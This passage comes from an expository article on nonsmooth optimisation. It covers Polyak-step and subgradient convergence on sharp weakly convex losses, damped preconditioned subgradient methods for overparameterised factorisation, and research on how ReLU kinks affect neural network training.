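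Davis, Drusvyatskiy and Paquette prove the general theorem under two hypotheses. The loss must be at least μ times the distance d to the zero-loss set. It must also be *ρ-weakly convex*, meaning that adding ½ρ‖θ‖² makes it convex. A weakly convex loss can curve downwards only by a limited amount, and any kinks must point downwards, as that of |x| does.

The proof follows the distance from θ to its nearest exact fit θ̄. Expanding the square after one Polyak step gives

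‖θ_new − θ̄‖² = d² − 2(L/‖g‖²) g·(θ − θ̄) + L²/‖g‖²

Weak convexity implies that g·(θ − θ̄) is at least L − ½ρd², so

‖θ_new − θ̄‖² ≤ d² − (L/‖g‖²)(L − ρd²)

If d is at most γμ/ρ for some γ < 1, linear growth gives L − ρd² ≥ (1 − γ)μd. Each step therefore multiplies the squared distance by at most 1 − (1 − γ)μ²/‖g‖². The constant ρ limits how far away the run can start but does not otherwise affect the rate.

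Loss C satisfies both hypotheses, with ρ = 1 and μ = 1/√2. The theory also rules out critical points whose distance from the hyperbola is between 0 and 2μ/ρ = √2. This bound cannot be improved, because the origin is a critical point of C at exactly that distance. The start (2, 1) is about 0.48 from the hyperbola, inside the limit μ/ρ ≈ 0.71. The theorem guarantees only that the first step cuts the squared distance by at least 3%, but the actual step cuts the distance by about 90%.

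If the minimum loss is unknown, a guess that is too high or too low can stop Polyak's method from reaching the minimum. The alternative is to shrink the step length by a constant factor each time. Under the same two hypotheses, *Subgradient methods for sharp weakly convex functions* (2018) proves that this converges linearly to the solution set, while a constant step converges linearly only down to a fixed error. In its experiments, Polyak's method was still clearly the fastest.

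If the steps shrink too fast, gradient descent can stop short of the minimum. On |x| from x = 1, steps of 0.1, 0.08, 0.064 and so on add up to only 0.5, so x never gets below 0.5. If each step is instead 0.95 times the previous one, starting again from 0.1, the steps add up to 2. Then x reaches zero after about 14 steps, and from then on |x| is never larger than the step just taken.

### What spare parameters do to the rate

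Linear growth fails when the model has spare capacity. In the matrix factorisation example with Y = diag(1, q), the distance between YYᵀ and its target is q², so even the unsquared loss grows only quadratically in the spare parameter q.

Near the origin, the loss |y| + x² is steep in y and nearly flat in x. Its gradient has length close to 1 there, so Polyak's step size is about |y| + x². With these steps, y bounces between roughly x² and −x², and each step reduces x by a fraction of only about 4x², which is 0.04% at x = 0.01. The loss falls like 1/(4k) after k steps.

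Díaz, Jiang and Labassi (2025), in *Preconditioned subgradient method for composite optimization*, restore a linear rate by changing the direction of the step as well as its length. For a loss h(F(θ)) their update is

θ_new = θ − γ (JᵀJ + λI)⁻¹ Jᵀv

where v is a subgradient of h at the outputs, γ is the step size and λ > 0 is a damping constant that changes during the run. Without damping, the inverse compensates for the slopes in J, so that a step moves the outputs, to first order, as a subgradient step on h would. For |y| + x², the outputs are y and x². From (x, y) = (0.1, 0.005), a plain Polyak step reduces x only to 0.097. An undamped preconditioned step with γ = ½(|y| + x²) reduces it to 0.0625, and the reduction is similar at smaller scales.

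Damping matters because J loses rank at an overparameterised exact fit. Without damping, the update multiplies the component of v associated with a singular value σ by 1/σ, which grows without bound as σ approaches zero. Damping changes this factor to σ/(σ² + λ), which never exceeds 1/(2√λ). Díaz and colleagues tested this on a 50-by-50 matrix of rank 2, using a factor Y with three columns. The undamped method diverged, the plain Polyak method converged sublinearly, and the damped method converged linearly.

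Their theorem gives a rate that depends only on h, provided h grows linearly on the set of outputs the model can produce and the Jacobian lines up with that set near the minimisers. They verify the second condition for matrix and tensor factorisation and for models with squared variables, but not for neural networks. Each step also requires solving a linear system, which is small for low-rank matrices but has one unknown per residual or per parameter for a general model.

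*Global Convergence of Sub-gradient Method for Robust Matrix Recovery* (Ma and Fattahi, 2022) proves that a small initialization cancels the slowdown from excess rank in matrix recovery with an absolute-error loss, which tolerates a few grossly wrong measurements. This remedy takes less computation, but the step size still needs care. *Rank Overspecified Robust Matrix Recovery* (2021) found that no schedule fixed in advance worked well for every choice of rank, and instead adapted the step size during the run.

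### Do ReLU kinks change training?

When the per-example loss has a kink at zero, the kink lies on the zero-loss set. ReLU kinks under squared loss differ because the jump in the loss's slope shrinks with the residuals, so they should affect gradient descent mainly while the loss is still positive.

Training reaches such kinks in practice. Wu, Şimşek and Ged (2024), in *Loss Landscape of Shallow ReLU-like Neural Networks*, trained 50 ReLU units on five examples from tiny initial weights. The weight vectors of one group of units turned until they were perpendicular to a training input and stayed there, and the run ended at a local minimum on that kink. *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (2021) shows that the slope software assigns to ReLU at zero should almost never matter in exact arithmetic, but that, because of rounding, training runs in 32-bit arithmetic hit points where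 it changes the computed gradient.

In *GD doesn't make the cut*, Kumar (2024) argues that theory for smooth losses misdescribes ReLU networks, for example in how fast they converge. For convex losses, the standard bound on the number of steps to reach error ε is of order 1/ε with a Lipschitz gradient and 1/ε² without one. Kumar trained two convolutional networks, VGG11 and VGG19, and found that training converged faster with the smooth activation GELU than with ReLU, especially in the deeper network. The difference disappeared with batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's inputs. GELU and ReLU also differ in more than the kink, and a very sharply bent Softplus, which is smooth, was slower than ReLU. Kumar has no explanation for the Softplus result.

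Accuracy comparisons are also mixed. In *Geometric Monomial (GEM)* (2026), GELU and similar smooth activations beat ReLU by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with a 20-layer network. On CIFAR-100 the differences were within noise. One version of GEM, which is also smooth, only matched ReLU on CIFAR-10, so smoothness alone does not explain the gain.

Kumar's clearest example is a penalty of λ₁ times the sum of absolute weights, which has a kink at zero. The penalty should push weights to zero, but with a constant step size α each weight ends up oscillating around zero at a scale of αλ₁. Starting from 0.5053 with α = 0.01, a weight ends up alternating between 0.0053 and −0.0047 when λ₁ = 1, and between 0.5053 and −0.4947 when λ₁ = 100, so the stronger penalty leaves larger weights. Gradient descent on |x| with a constant step size behaves the same way, and shrinking the step size over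 time removes the oscillation.

Kumar also disputes claims about the edge of stability. Gradient descent on a convex loss with bounded subgradients never diverges to infinity, whatever the step size, so Kumar concludes that the edge of stability is not special to neural networks. But Kumar's definition of unstable convergence is much weaker than the behaviour Cohen and colleagues measured in tanh networks, which have no kinks. In those networks the sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there, whereas the sharpness of |x| is zero wherever it is defined.

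Kumar also disputes the explanation that training stays bounded because the loss grows more slowly than a quadratic around its minima. The counterexample is the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small residuals and linear for large ones. With one parameter and η = 10, gradient descent started at 0.05 moves to −0.45, then to 4.05, and then alternates between −5.95 and 4.05. The slower growth away from the minimum stops the divergence here, so the example counts against the explanation only if "around" means arbitrarily close to the minimum.

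Kumar's objection to the evidence for that explanation is stronger. That evidence came from finite differences of the loss in ReLU networks, at minima where the second derivative may not exist.

There seems to be no published reply to Kumar, but two later papers support the point that theory for smooth losses does not carry over unchanged to losses with kinks. *Why Smooth Stability Assumptions Fail for ReLU Learning* (Katende, 2025) proves that no single bound on how fast the gradient changes can hold everywhere for ReLU networks, even when training looks stable.

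Itin (2026), in *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning*, measures an effect of the kinks directly. If a step changes a unit's input by δ, the unit switches on or off for a fraction of examples proportional to |δ|. On each of those examples, a linear prediction of the unit's output is off by an amount of order |δ|, so the average error over all examples is of order δ². Computed Hessians leave out this kind of curvature, as in Arjevani's example. In Itin's ReLU networks on CIFAR-10, these switches accounted for most of the loss change that a quadratic model missed. In theory, replacing ReLU with Softplus removes the δ² term, however narrow the smoothed bend. Itin also derives the missing curvature exactly for a student network with one hidden layer and Gaussian inputs. It can be positive or negative, and it is zero when the student matches its teacher.
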